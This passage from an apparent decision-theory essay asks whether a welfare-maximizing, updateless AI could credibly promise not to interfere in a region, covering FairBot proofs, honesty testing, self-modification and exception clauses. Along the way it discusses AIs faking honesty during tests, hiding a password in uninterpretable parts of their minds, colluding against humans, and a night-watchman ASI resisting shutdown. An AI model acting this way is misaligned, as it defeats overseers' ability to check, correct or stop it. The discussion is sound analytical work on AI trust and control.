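Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. Hodgson thought that promising among utilitarians would fail for a similar reason. The proof that the FairBots cooperate is short. Let $A$ be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and $B$ the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The notation $\Box A$ means "Peano arithmetic contains a proof of $A$".

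1. The second FairBot's code makes it cooperate if a proof of $A$ exists, so $\Box A\rightarrow B$. Likewise, $\Box B\rightarrow A$. Peano arithmetic can prove both of these facts from the code.
2. Together they give $(\Box A\wedge\Box B)\rightarrow(A\wedge B)$.
3. Anyone with a proof of "$A$ and $B$" can derive a proof of each part, so $\Box(A\wedge B)\rightarrow(\Box A\wedge\Box B)$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 give $\Box(A\wedge B)\rightarrow(A\wedge B)$. In words, if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate.
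5. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that whenever Peano arithmetic proves a statement of the form $\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, it also proves $\varphi$. So it proves $A\wedge B$.

A FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When two FairBots play each other, Löb's theorem guarantees that this proof exists, so both find it and cooperate, even though mutual defection might seem just as consistent.

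This version searches through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch showed that a FairBot that stops searching at a fixed proof length still cooperates with its copy if the limit is large enough. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists how large the limit must be as an open problem. Such proofs are easy to get wrong by hand, so *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents versions checked by Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

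FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste and prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against any program that always cooperates. If the region's people accepted every promise, an AI that reasoned like PrudentBot would cheat them.

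The people could instead follow FairBot's rule and consent only if they can prove that the AI will stay out. An AI that would break its promise would then never get the powers, and the AI would have good reason to adopt a promise-keeping policy that they could check. But they would also refuse an honest AI whose policy was too complicated for such a proof, and so lose the bargain.

The proof requires a complete and accurate copy of the code that will make the decision. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial, and they think humans' ability to read one another resembles it only very slightly. People would also need to know what to prove. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, nobody knows what theorem one could prove about an AI acting in an unknown environment that would mean the AI was good for everyone. Proving that it would stay out of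 one region is a smaller goal, but "staying out" is still hard to define in terms of the AI's code.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat proof as a stand-in for other ways of reasoning about a mind, so understanding the AI well might be enough to tell whether it would keep its promise. Humans lack that understanding too. Levine reports that even engineers often cannot follow how their AI systems think, except by reading the text the systems write while reasoning, and that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything.

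### Would people who could check the promise still need it?

Soares argues that people who could check such a bargain would not need it. Before releasing the paperclip maximizer, they would have to find in its mind an exact concept of what they wanted for their half of the universe, and confirm that its promise used that concept and that no hidden part of the AI would later overwrite the promise. He thinks that people who could do this could, with more work, build an AI that did what they wanted without a bargain. He also thinks they would find it easier to recognize an AI that was unconditionally good to them than one that was good only because of a complicated deal.

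This is persuasive for a paperclip maximizer, whose aims have nothing to do with human interests. In the region case, the AI is already benevolent and only its restraint is in doubt. Building a friendly AI would not solve the problem if "friendly" meant wanting the most welfare, because that kind of AI would be tempted to interfere. The designers would have to build one that also cared about people's independence for its own sake, as Carlsmith recommends. If they could reliably recognize that trait, they would not need the promise. Soares's claim therefore holds for designers if "friendly" is replaced with "restrained".

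This argument is weaker for the region's people, because another country may have built the AI and left them only to accept or refuse its promise. They might learn to check an AI they could not have built, just as a mechanic can find out whether a car works without being able to build one. They also need to check only whether the AI would keep its promise not to interfere, not whether it shares all human values. They would still have to settle some hard questions, such as whether the AI may sell cheap medicine across the border or broadcast advice that changes how people vote.

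The AI's benevolence makes it harder to tell from its behavior whether it would keep its promise. An AI that would keep the promise and one that would break it would both have cured patients elsewhere and treated people gently, because both care about welfare. Any evidence that the AI cares about the sick is also evidence that it will be tempted to break its promise. The people would have to learn how it makes decisions, including whether it will still follow its original policy once it has its powers.

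A mistake might also do less harm if the AI is benevolent. If the worst it would do is force a cure on people, they might reasonably accept a 40% chance that it breaks its promise. But if they would accept that risk without trying to predict what the AI will do, an AI that would break its promise gets the powers as easily as one that would keep it, and the AI loses its reason to keep the promise. So even people who could tolerate a breach need to make their consent depend on the AI's policy.

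### An honest AI that can bind itself

The essay *Honorable AI* describes a bargain in which humans first find or create an AI that is about as capable as a person and exceptionally honourable. They ask it to stop dangerous AI projects for a thousand years, disturbing human life as little as possible, and then to leave with half of the universe's resources. The bargain does not require them to read the AI's mind while it considers the offer. If it promises, they let it act freely and grow more capable.

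Two simpler traits can make an AI honourable enough. It never lies, and it can turn itself into an agent that will do a particular thing and can tell whether it has succeeded. When humans ask whether it will carry out the deal, it can say yes only if that is true. If it prefers the deal to nothing, it commits itself, truthfully says yes, and later does what it said. Gauthier's farmer keeps his word for a similar reason.

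In the original region case, an honest AI can't get the 102 units it could have gained by making a false promise. It can refuse to promise and get nothing, or commit itself to staying out and get 100. An updateless AI that never lied would commit itself and still stay out after the handover. The people's consent would depend on the AI's policy, because an honest AI that wasn't going to stay out would tell them so.

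A strict welfare maximizer would lie whenever lying did more good, so the designers would have to add honesty as a separate trait. Adding honesty departs less from welfare maximization than making the AI permanently value keeping its promises, because the AI has to be honest only when it makes the promise.

The difficulty now is finding an honest AI. *Honorable AI* suggests generating many candidates and testing each one. The testers would read what it had written about problems like Parfit's hitchhiker, check its record of keeping promises, and reject it if anything was unclear. The method starts to work when fewer dishonest candidates than honest ones pass. If one candidate in a million is honourable enough and half of those pass, then fewer than about one in two million of the others can be allowed to pass. A candidate that suspects it is being tested has a strong reason to fake honesty,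 so the essay recommends discarding any group of AIs that has worked this out. It also warns against training an AI to write good essays about the hitchhiker, because that would mainly improve its essays rather than make it more honourable.

Parfit's driver reads faces almost perfectly, and humans would be much worse at judging an unfamiliar mind. A defender of the plan can allow for this by changing the desert story so that the driver uses a microphone to listen from a distance to stranded travellers talking to themselves. Some say they would pay and plainly mean it. Others are hard to make out, and she drives past them. She makes mistakes, but travellers still do better if they are the kind who would pay, because she hears what they really think.

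So people who are poor at reading an AI can still give it reason to keep its promise, provided that their judgement responds to its policy. The microphone works because the travellers do not know that anyone is listening, but an AI that knows it is being read can control what its readers observe. Soares imagines an AI that hides a password in parts of its mind that humans do not understand, then cooperates only with those able to find it. The AI would deal honestly with more capable AIs, which would find the password, while humans would see a mostly understandable mind and trust it.

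An AI might also break a promise to people whose conduct it finds terrible. Suppose someone promises to leave a planet of aliens alone, knowing that they eat their own children. As she becomes wiser and more powerful, she may decide that she should never have made the promise and that no decent person would want her to keep it. An AI may think the same if it finds children suffering from a curable disease in the region it promised to leave alone. This could happen even if the AI promised honestly, because it may have been wrong about its ability to bind itself.

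*Honorable AI* mentions another trait that would suit the region better, a deep respect for the autonomy of beings that already exist. An AI with this trait would let people go on with their lives even if it thought those lives were empty and could replace them with better ones. The region would then not need a promise. According to the essay, this trait is probably harder to obtain than honour.

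### Powerful onlookers

Even if the region's people cannot read the AI, somebody else might be able to. Soares accepts that an FDT agent would cooperate with a rock if enough of its other opponents cared how it treated rocks. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement gives prison terms for the Prisoner's Dilemma that show how this could work. Two prisoners who cooperate serve two years each, and two who defect serve three each. If only one defects, he serves one year and the other serves four.

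Suppose some opponents are rocks, and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that always cooperates serves two years every time. An agent that defects against rocks serves one year when it meets a rock and three when it meets anyone else. So cooperating with rocks is the better policy if fewer than half of the opponents are rocks.

Some people hope that an AI would spare humanity because it might one day meet alien civilizations or their AIs, or might suspect that someone is running it in a simulation to see how it behaves. The aliens, their AIs or whoever runs the simulation might refuse to deal with an AI that had betrayed its makers. The AI may be unable to undo a betrayal, and restraint would use only a small part of its resources. A CDT agent could find this reasoning persuasive too, since its treatment of humans would cause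 others to trust or avoid it.

Soares answers that onlookers can influence an AI only as much as what they are willing to offer it in return allows. He doubts that aliens would offer a paperclip maximizer enough to make up for giving up half of the reachable universe, or that many of them would object to it exploiting people who had trusted it without checking. He also sees no particular reason to expect anyone running a simulation to reward kindness to humans. They might instead reward an AI for pursuing its goals well.

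The region's inhabitants ask for far less than half the universe, so a much smaller incentive would be enough. But the onlookers would also have to object to the AI breaking its promise, and some might approve if it did so to cure the disease. Powerful onlookers could probably examine the AI's mind and might find that it keeps promises to anyone who can check. They would then have little reason to avoid dealing with it, just as a mechanic may buy from a dealer who cheats only customers who know nothing about cars.

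An onlooker would be more useful before the handover. A second AI might be able to read the first and tell the region's people whether the first would stay out. Their consent would then depend on the first AI's policy, even though they could not read it themselves. But they would have to trust the second AI, and Levine warns that AIs able to read each other might collude against humans without being noticed. If the second AI also wanted the most welfare, it would have the same reason as the first to get the handover approved, which is to see the disease cured. The people should look for an adviser that gains nothing from the handover, and they would still need some way to check its honesty.

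### Would the promise survive self-improvement?

Before they consent, the region's people can examine only the AI that exists at that time. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement recommends thinking of a young AI and the superintelligence it becomes as different people, and points out that most adults do not feel bound by promises they made at age four. Yudkowsky and Soares advise caution with this comparison. One difference is that a child has little say in the sort of adult she becomes, whereas an AI may design its own successor.

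In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would want to change how its later self decides. They treat the agent as a series of moments, each making one decision. An earlier moment trusts a later one if, given the chance to modify the later one, it would prefer not to. A property "tiles" if agents that have it are not motivated to get rid of it. Causal decision theory (CDT) does not tile in Newcomb's problem.

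Their first result concerns Dai's revised version of UDT, which chooses a whole policy. Suppose the AI considers a policy $\pi_m$ of rewriting itself in June so that it will interfere in July. Another policy, $\mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)$, produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. The AI simply interferes in July. If a policy's value depends only on outward behaviour, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[u\mid \pi_m\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[u\mid \mathrm{eff}(\pi_m)\right],$$

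where $u$ is the agent's utility. Rewriting itself can never give the AI a better result than it could have got by choosing the right policy in the first place. If staying out is the best policy, it gains nothing by turning itself into an AI that interferes. The same reasoning covers a separate successor if the policy specifies what successor to build and how that successor should treat the region.

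Demski and colleagues do not find this result very satisfying. The agent uses one calculation to work out everything it will ever do, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot foresee. A real AI would need that trust, because it could not predict every decision of a more intelligent successor.

They therefore prove a second result for Dai's original version of UDT, in which the agent chooses one response at a time. It knows that its later self will use the same decision rule, but not what that self will choose. The proof needs much stronger assumptions. Each rewrite may change only one response and not cause further rewriting. The agent must expect its separate choices to fit together. It must also value its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best one. They compare this last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before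 you know which move it is.

An AI that became a superintelligence would change a huge number of responses at once, so the second result does not apply to it. Demski and colleagues present both proofs as sketches and say such theorems are still far from offering much practical advice. The proofs also assume that the agent evaluates its options with the same prior and utility throughout. They give an updateless AI less reason to abandon its promise deliberately, but they do not rule out that it could change its values by mistake while redesigning itself.

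*Honorable AI* suggests that most people, if offered many quick ways to improve their own minds, would damage their characters and forget their promises. Someone unusually careful might do better, especially if she could try each change on a copy of herself first. The essay is optimistic partly because keeping your own character while you grow seems much easier than creating a new mind that shares your values. It also suggests that the AI could promise not to become much more capable until it had finished its task. The promise to the region has no end date, so that limit would have to last as long as the promise. The limit would also reduce what the AI could do for everyone else, and a welfare maximizer would accept it only if the region's consent were worth more than the lost growth.

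## What exceptions would an updateless AI allow itself?

A promise with no end date will probably have to cover events that nobody considered when the AI made it. People who don't want an AI replacing their officials may still want its help if a plague is about to kill most of the population. Updateless decision theory (UDT) can allow for this, because the best policy may be one where the agent stays out in almost every situation but intervenes in a few.

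### Three policies compared

Suppose the AI can choose never to interfere, to interfere only in catastrophes, or to interfere whenever it helps. In this invented example, the bargain is worth 100 units. There is a 1% chance of a catastrophe in which interfering would add 2,000 units, so being free to respond is worth 20 units on average. Everyday interference, such as replacing bad officials, would add another 30. People accept the AI's promise more often when it would interfere on fewer occasions.

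| Policy | Trust rate | Value if people accept | Value before the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never interfere | 0.9 | 100 | 90 |
| Interfere only in catastrophes | 0.8 | 120 | 96 |
| Interfere whenever it helps | 0.4 | 150 | 60 |

If an AI had to choose between always keeping its promise and breaking it at will, it would always keep it. The catastrophe exception does better than either. It gains 20 of the 50 units that unlimited interference would bring and lowers the trust rate by 0.1 instead of 0.5.

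The exception stops being worthwhile if people suspect it is a pretext. Once its trust rate falls below 0.75, the policy is worth less than 90, and the unconditional promise is better. An updateless AI would then stay out even during the catastrophe. It would give up 2,000 units, twenty times the value of the bargain, because people would have suspected it of planning to abuse the exception.

Whether the AI should make the exception also depends on how likely the catastrophe seemed in advance. If the chance was 0.5% instead of 1%, being free to respond is worth 10, the policy is worth 88, and the AI again does better to promise without exceptions. But people who fear a plague might accept a promise more readily if it has a rescue clause. The exception would then raise the trust rate, giving the AI good reason to include it.

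Suppose people accept an AI with a narrow exception as often as one that would use the exception as an excuse. The AI then does better to interfere whenever it helps, because once accepted, it gets 150 from that policy and 120 from the narrow exception. People who expect this will assume that any AI whose promise has an exception will interfere at will. At a trust rate of 0.4, the narrow exception is worth only 48 (0.4 × 120). An unconditional promise may be easier to check, because people don't need to find out what the AI would count as a catastrophe.

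### What keeps an exception narrow

A clause that permits interference "when suffering is extreme" leaves the AI to decide what is extreme. If the clause instead permits interference when the region's own registers show more than 10,000 deaths from one disease in a month, people can check whether it applies. This second clause will miss a disaster that kills slowly, and officials could keep the AI out by falsifying the registers. But people can predict when the AI will use it, and the trust rate depends on those predictions.

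A fixed trigger can give the AI a reason to let a catastrophe get worse. Suppose deaths are at 9,000 a month and rising, and the AI's promise allows it to slow the disease by selling medicine across the border. If it expects to do much more good by taking over the hospitals, which it can do only once deaths reach 10,000 a month, it may prefer to sell nothing and wait. The clause should therefore exclude catastrophes that the AI caused or could have prevented by permitted means.

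Another safeguard is to have someone other than the AI decide whether the trigger has been met. Suppose that people's suspicions have reduced the trust rate of the catastrophe exception to 0.7, which makes it worth 84. The AI then offers to act only if an independent panel agrees. The panel is cautious and withholds approval in one real catastrophe out of five, so the exception adds 16 units instead of 20. If the panel brings the trust rate back up to 0.8, the policy is worth 92.8 and beats the unconditional promise, so an AI that maximizes welfare can prefer to leave the decision to a panel that makes more mistakes than it would.

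After an irrevocable handover, no panel can force the AI to obey. An updateless AI still waits for the panel's approval because waiting is part of the policy it chose. The panel is mainly useful before the handover, when people are trying to establish what the AI will do, because the rule "it acts only if these people say yes" is easier to look for in a mind than a concept of catastrophe. That advantage disappears if the AI appoints the panel's members or is their only source of evidence.

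### Exceptions written in advance and exceptions found on the spot

An AI that drafts its exceptions before the handover has to weigh what each one gains against the trust it loses, but if it thinks of an exception afterwards, it may consider only the gain.

Suppose that everyday interference consists of ten kinds of action, each worth 3 units on average, and that each one the AI allows itself lowers the trust rate by 0.04. The AI starts with only the catastrophe exception, which is worth 0.8 × 120, or 96. Before the handover, adding one kind of everyday interference would reduce this to 0.76 × 123, or about 93.5, so the AI rejects it. After the handover, an AI that takes trust for granted compares 123 with 120 and adopts it, then compares 126 with 123 and adopts another. It can reach the tenth step without any dishonesty or arithmetic error, and by then it interferes whenever that helps.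 If people had foreseen this, the policy would have been worth 0.4 × 150, or 60.

Exceptions that an AI thinks of on the spot also tend to look narrower than they are. The AI can describe its situation in so much detail that the exception seems to apply nowhere else, and so to reduce trust very little. For example, it might specify this strain of the disease, in this district, under a health minister who won't take advice. But any situation is rare when described in enough detail, so an AI that made exceptions for rare situations would have one for every situation.

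An ideal UDT agent could wait until a case arose to ask whether its original policy included an exception for it, and it would get the same answer as it would have years earlier. No real AI can list every situation in advance, so it would have to work out parts of its policy as it went along. It could still ask whether the exception would have been worth including at the start, given how much less people would have trusted the AI. But its answer would depend on a guess about how people would have reacted to a clause they never saw, and they could not have predicted that guess when they consented. Written terms avoid this problem for the cases they cover, but not for unforeseen discoveries.

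### Hooker's disaster clause

Moral philosophers have argued about exceptions of this kind for decades. Rule-consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best expected consequences if nearly everyone accepted them. Like an updateless AI, they choose rules by their expected results and follow them even when breaking one would do more good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* sets out the standard objection that rule-consequentialism collapses into judging each act separately. Whenever stealing would do more good, a rule against stealing "except in this case" has better results than the plain rule. With enough exceptions, the rules permit exactly what a case-by-case maximizer would do. Rule-consequentialists reply that they rank rules by the effects of people learning and accepting them, not only by the effects of people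 obeying them. A long list of exceptions is hard to teach. It also tempts people to think an exception applies to them, and makes everyone less sure that others will keep their promises or leave their property alone.

Only part of this reply applies to an AI, which could easily learn a code with a million exceptions. The philosopher Brad Hooker, the theory's best-known recent defender, allows for something similar, since his definition excludes generations living after any development that makes complex codes much easier to learn (quoted in full in Woollard (2022), *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*). The concern about other people's confidence still applies. The AI's exceptions have to be few and simple because humans must understand them, and humans with better tools for reading the AI could safely accept more.

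Hooker (2020) argues in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that people would not trust neighbours who calculated the best act each time, because everyone knows that personal bias distorts such calculations. They would spend much of their effort protecting themselves and would rarely help anyone now in return for help later. The region's people would distrust even an unbiased agent that calculated this way, because its aim differs from theirs.

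The complaint about rule worship is most serious when following a rule would lead to disaster. Hooker answers with a clause that overrides the other rules when necessary to prevent a disaster. The collapse objection then returns, because an agent that may break any rule to prevent something bad enough seems to be weighing each case after all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, a case-by-case maximizer breaks a rule for even a slightly better result, whereas the disaster clause applies only when far more is at stake.

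This reply is weaker for a powerful welfare maximizer than for people, who seldom have the chance to do enormous good by stealing. If the AI can fill the region with beings that get far more welfare from the region's resources than the inhabitants do, leaving the region alone always forgoes an enormous amount of welfare. An exception that depends only on how much welfare is at stake would apply from the first day. The AI's exception therefore has to specify particular harms to the inhabitants, such as mass death, and must not count a missed opportunity as a disaster.

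Hooker's clause would also allow too many exceptions to this promise. He thinks what counts as a disaster depends on the rule in question, and that it takes far less to justify breaking a promise than seriously injuring someone. Woollard agrees, since it would be absurd to forbid breaking a promise to save a life. But someone in the region will always be dying of something the AI could prevent, so if one death were enough, the AI would interfere every day. Woollard's own account handles this better. She counts a situation as a disaster, relative to a rule and a context, if the best rules would permit breaking that rule in that context to avoid it. When the point of a promise is to keep out a helper who could save lives, the best rules would permit breaking it only to prevent something far worse than a single death.

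It is still unclear where to draw the line. The philosopher Richard Arneson asked why it would be wrong to follow the rules when doing so leads to disaster, but not when it leads to a near disaster. Leonard Kahn developed the problem in *Rule consequentialism and disasters* (2013). In his example, as Woollard reports it, a demon will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John lies to Harriet. John should lie. He should also lie if there is one Londoner fewer, and so on as the number falls. But if the number eventually becomes too small to count as a disaster, one person must make the difference between a disaster and something less.

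Kahn thinks there is a precise cut-off, where allowing everyone to break the rule stops having better results than forbidding it. Woollard doubts that the best code would contain one, because people would struggle to learn a separate number for every rule and situation, or to believe that one victim more or less makes a great moral difference. She thinks the vagueness of Hooker's theory about such cases counts in its favour.

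A vague cut-off suits a moral code for humans better than it suits the AI's promise. The AI can remember any number of exact cut-offs, and exact ones let people predict what it will do. It can set the line at 10,000 deaths without believing that the 10,000th death matters more than the others. If it lowered the line each time a case fell just short, the line would end up at one death. This explains why an updateless AI would not intervene to prevent 9,999 deaths, but it will not satisfy anyone who thinks, like Arneson, that those people have as strong a claim to rescue.

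An exception for preventing extinction is especially hard to limit. Hooker argues that a rule requiring people to prevent disasters can demand only so much of them, because a more demanding rule would be harder to teach to everyone. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that this limit does not hold when the survival of humanity is at stake. An AI that gives great weight to future generations could find a tiny risk of extinction in almost any laboratory, and perhaps in some elections. The exception would need to specify a minimum probability as well as the harm, and someone other than the AI would have to estimate that probability.

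### The night-watchman proposal

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* gives a nearly complete list of exceptions. Its artificial superintelligence would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and it would prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that might act against its purpose. It would leave ordinary murders to the police. The proposal assumes that the AI reliably follows its terms and does not try to maximize welfare, so it leaves open which of these powers an updateless welfare maximizer would want to include in its promise.

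The AI would almost certainly want to stop invasions. If Russia prepared to attack Poland, the night watchman would warn Russia that it would fail, and if Russia attacked anyway, it would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. Protection from neighbours is hardly an exception for a region that only wants to govern itself, and it would probably make people more willing to accept the promise. But the terms can be unclear. A commenter on the proposal asks what the AI should do if China sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. The proposal suggests that the major powers might have to exempt Taiwan to get China's agreement, and calls this sad but perhaps necessary. A welfare maximizer would accept the exemption if China's consent was worth more than the expected harm to the Taiwanese.

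An exception for genocide also seems worth including. Genocide is extremely harmful, most people don't plan to commit it, and potential victims have reason to welcome the exception. But the same commenter asks whether the AI would intervene if the persecuted group tried to secede. A careful clause would let the AI stop the killing but leave the people on both sides to settle the border.

Engineered pandemics are a harder case because the AI has to watch laboratories inside the protected domain and step in on suspicion, before there is any harm for people to verify. The proposal calls for surveillance that intrudes as little as possible, which it tentatively describes as not very difficult. In the comments, one reader suggests an AI inspector whose memory can be wiped, so that only its report on weapons leaves the building. Another replies that people will not believe the searches are only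 for stopping bioweapons, and that even if they are at first, others will be tempted to use them for something else. An updateless AI would probably want this exception, since a pandemic could kill people everywhere, but it might have to hand the inspections to somebody the region trusts more. The disease in the original region case would not qualify, because nobody engineered it.

A rival superintelligence could destroy everything the AI gained from the bargain. Suppose the bargain is worth 100 to the AI, and there is a 5% chance that somebody in the region will build a rival that destroys all of that value. An unconditional promise that people accept 90% of the time is worth 0.9 × 95, or 85.5. An exception that reliably prevents the rival preserves the full 100, so the AI should include it if people would accept the promise with the exception more than 85.5% of the time.

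The region's people have good reason to be wary of this clause, because an AI they built to defend themselves against interference would count as a rival. The clause therefore removes their last chance of enforcing the promise. The night watchman could inspect other AIs instead of banning them, and it would keep improving itself so that it could safely permit more capable ones. The region could then have powerful AI, but never one strong enough to resist the night watchman.

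Some of the night watchman's other duties would bring less trust for a given gain. One is preventing "underhanded negotiation tactics", a term one commenter considers ambiguous because negotiators always use whatever leverage they have. Another is blocking early claims to space. The proposal's example is a treaty in which England in 1700 gives up its claims in Canada in return for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. Such a treaty would have no authority today, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and had no idea how much they were giving away. The same two objections apply to Bostrom's proposed bargain over the Milky Way, so a welfare maximizer that wanted the rest of the universe would resist this clause.

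One option in the proposal for unclear cases is a panel that would interpret the terms much as courts interpret laws. The AI might also simulate such a panel, or work out a fair bargain between the world's powers, weighted by their power. A simulated panel is only as independent as the AI running it, and a small region would fare badly in any such bargain. A human panel is better suited to keeping exceptions narrow. One commenter observes that powerful parties have rarely deferred to impartial judges, even when suitable people were available. An updateless AI would have a reason to defer that most states lack, if people could predict whether it would.

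Another option in the proposal is to divide the work between systems that separately decide what to do, verify that the action is within the AI's powers, and carry it out. This would help the region only if the verifying system did not itself have the goal of maximizing welfare.

Finally, the major powers could, by consensus, amend the night watchman's duties or retire it. The proposal would not name those powers, so that today's great powers would not keep their position for centuries. Until the major powers agreed on a change, the AI would resist anyone who tried to shut it down or alter its aims.

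If its promise can be amended, a welfare maximizer could interfere without breaking its word. It could stay out of the region for years while persuading the major powers to widen the promise's exceptions, and a superintelligence might be very persuasive. The region's people would want a veto over any change to the terms that protect them. An updateless AI would grant the veto if it valued the added trust more than the amendments it expected them to block.

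## What does it cost to fix a policy before learning more?

The AI and the region's people can write exceptions only for events they have thought of, but the AI will keep learning for as long as its promise lasts. Suppose the region's farms raise trillions of insects for animal feed. When the AI makes its promise, it thinks there is a 2% chance that these insects can suffer, and the promise includes no exception for them. Ten years later, the AI becomes sure that they can suffer and that closing the farms would add 3,000 units of welfare.

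As before, the bargain is worth 100, and people accept 90% of AIs that would keep the promise and 30% of those that would break it. The AI estimates early on that being free to close the farms is worth 60 on average. A policy of keeping the promise is then worth 0.9 × 100, or 90, and a policy of breaking it is worth 0.3 × (100 + 60), or 48.

After the discovery, a fully updateless AI still compares 90 with 48, so it leaves the farms alone. An AI that updates on everything compares 100 with 3,100 and closes them. A partly updateless AI might accept what it has learned about insects but still treat people's trust as depending on its policy. It would then compare 90 with 0.3 × 3,100, or 930, and also close the farms. If closing the farms added only 150 units, the partly updateless AI would compare 90 with 75 and leave them alone, while the updating AI would still close them.

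The fully updateless AI stays out because of its first estimate of the chance that insects suffer, which it made when it knew least. If that estimate had been 20%, being free to close the farms would have been worth 600, and breaking the promise would have been the better policy, worth 210 against 90 for keeping it. The two policies are equal at about 6.7%, so whether the insects go on suffering depends on whether the first estimate was above or below that.

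### Why the AI cannot learn everything and then decide what to use

People have less reason to trust an AI if they foresee that its conduct will change with what it learns. An AI that does not update keeps their trust, but it cannot use everything it learns and may act for centuries on a mistaken early belief.

The AI can't avoid this choice by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. A fully updateless AI can study the insects and close farms everywhere outside the region, because its policy is to use the discovery there. But it still has to decide that the discovery counts outside the region and not inside it. If it decides after seeing how much the insects suffer, a large enough discovery will change its decision, and people who predict this will trust it less. If it decides without regard to what it found, it is following a rule based on its early beliefs, and that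 rule may be bad. A further procedure for choosing which facts to use would face the same problem.

Many partly updateless agents fall between the two extremes. One such agent might update on what it learns about biology but not on whether people trusted it. Another might update on the results of its own calculations but not on anything it observes. Neither can be ranked as more updateless than the other, because each uses information that the other ignores.

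Demski and colleagues analyze a version of counterfactual mugging in which the agent stands to lose $10 or gain $100. Omega's coin is biased, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If Omega forecasts only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to use those tosses to estimate the bias, and to pay unless the chance of heads is above 10/11. If Omega's reward instead depends on how likely the agent is to pay across all the sequences of practice tosses it might have seen, the best policy is to ignore the tosses and always pay. So the agent should act on a piece of information if the predictor's forecast takes that information as given.

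By this test, the AI may use any evidence about insects that both sides had before the handover, since the people took it into account in their forecast. It should ignore a discovery made ten years later if the people consented because they expected it not to interfere, whatever it found. The AI must still use its prior to weigh its policies, and the theory does not specify which prior it should have.

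Wei Dai lists unsolved problems with UDT in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. In the comments, he writes that he would be unsatisfied if the choice of prior turned out to be subjective or arbitrary. A commenter answers that it is subjective, and that no prior is best everywhere, because an agent tends to do well in worlds like the ones its prior favours. The commenter may well be right, in which case the region's people would have to find out the AI's prior as well as its decision theory. Two AIs with the same aims and decision theory would treat the farms differently if one had a prior of 2% and the other 20%.

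### Possibilities nobody had thought of

The AI had a prior probability to use in the insect case, but it would have none if it discovered that the programs running the region's power grid were conscious and miserable, an idea it had never considered.

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin compare two ways of responding to such a discovery. A closed-minded agent ignores the new idea and carries on with its plan. An open-minded agent works out what probability it should have assigned to the idea at the start. Among the policies that fit what it has already done, it then switches to the one that would have been best from that starting point.

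Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Alice faces a driver who can predict her perfectly. If her policy is never to swerve, he will swerve, so she adopts that policy. Then she sees him driving straight at her, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers never swerve whatever she does. Her payoff is $-1$ if she swerves and $-10$ if they crash. If she should have given probability $p$ to meeting such a driver, her original policy was worth $-10p$, while a policy of swerving when the other driver goes straight was worth $-1$. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves if $p$ is more than one in ten, while a closed-minded Alice keeps to her original policy and drives straight.

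An open-minded AI could therefore reopen its promise to the region, though it would still have to count the trust that a less reliable policy would have lost. If helping the programs is worth 3,000 units, the AI should interfere only if it ought to have given the idea a probability above 6.7% from the beginning. The weakness is that the AI chooses this probability when it already knows the answer. Macé and colleagues would like agents to have principles for assigning probabilities to any set of ideas, but they leave open which ones. As an unrealistic illustration, they mention treating all possibilities as equally likely, which would give the miserable programs a probability of one half and lead the AI to interfere. A principle that favoured simple hypotheses might make the probability low enough that the AI would not interfere.

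Open-mindedness also lets other people manipulate the agent. A driver who can predict Alice has a reason to drive straight at her, because that makes her think of reckless drivers and swerve. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always both avoid such manipulation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior. They prefer that the agent follow that policy, and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent. In the region's case, a company that wanted the farmland could hire philosophers to keep giving the AI new ideas about who might be suffering there.

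An open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded if other people respond better to a fixed policy, perhaps because it is easier to predict. Suppose the region's people accept 90% of closed-minded AIs but only 70% of open-minded ones. Staying open-minded is then worthwhile only if the AI's future ideas will add more than about 29 units to the bargain, and the AI can hardly estimate the value of ideas it has not had. It might close its mind about this one promise and stay open-minded about everything else. Even then, its plan might not cover the situation it faces, for instance if it had promised to obey a council that no longer exists.

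The AI may also revise its theory of welfare. Suppose it starts out counting only pleasure and pain, and later concludes that achievement matters so much that the quiet, contented lives in the region contain little welfare. UDT takes the agent's measure of value as given, so it does not settle how the AI should respond. The AI could treat the two theories as hypotheses and keep weighing them by their original probabilities, as it did with the insects. Or it could adopt the new theory as its aim and judge every policy by it, including the promise it made years ago. It might then conclude that the promise was a bad policy from the start, even after allowing for the trust it gained.

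The people would be safer if the AI fixed its theory of welfare along with its promise. But it would then keep acting on any moral mistake in that theory, both in the region and everywhere else. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values.

### Beliefs that change without new evidence

The AI can also change its mind by thinking for longer. An agent has logical uncertainty when it does not know what follows from facts it already has, such as whether a certain 500-digit number is prime. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that the dominant theories of rational choice rule this out by assuming that an agent can do every relevant calculation. In its ideal form, UDT requires more calculation than most theories, so a real AI would have to choose its policy from a rough estimate.

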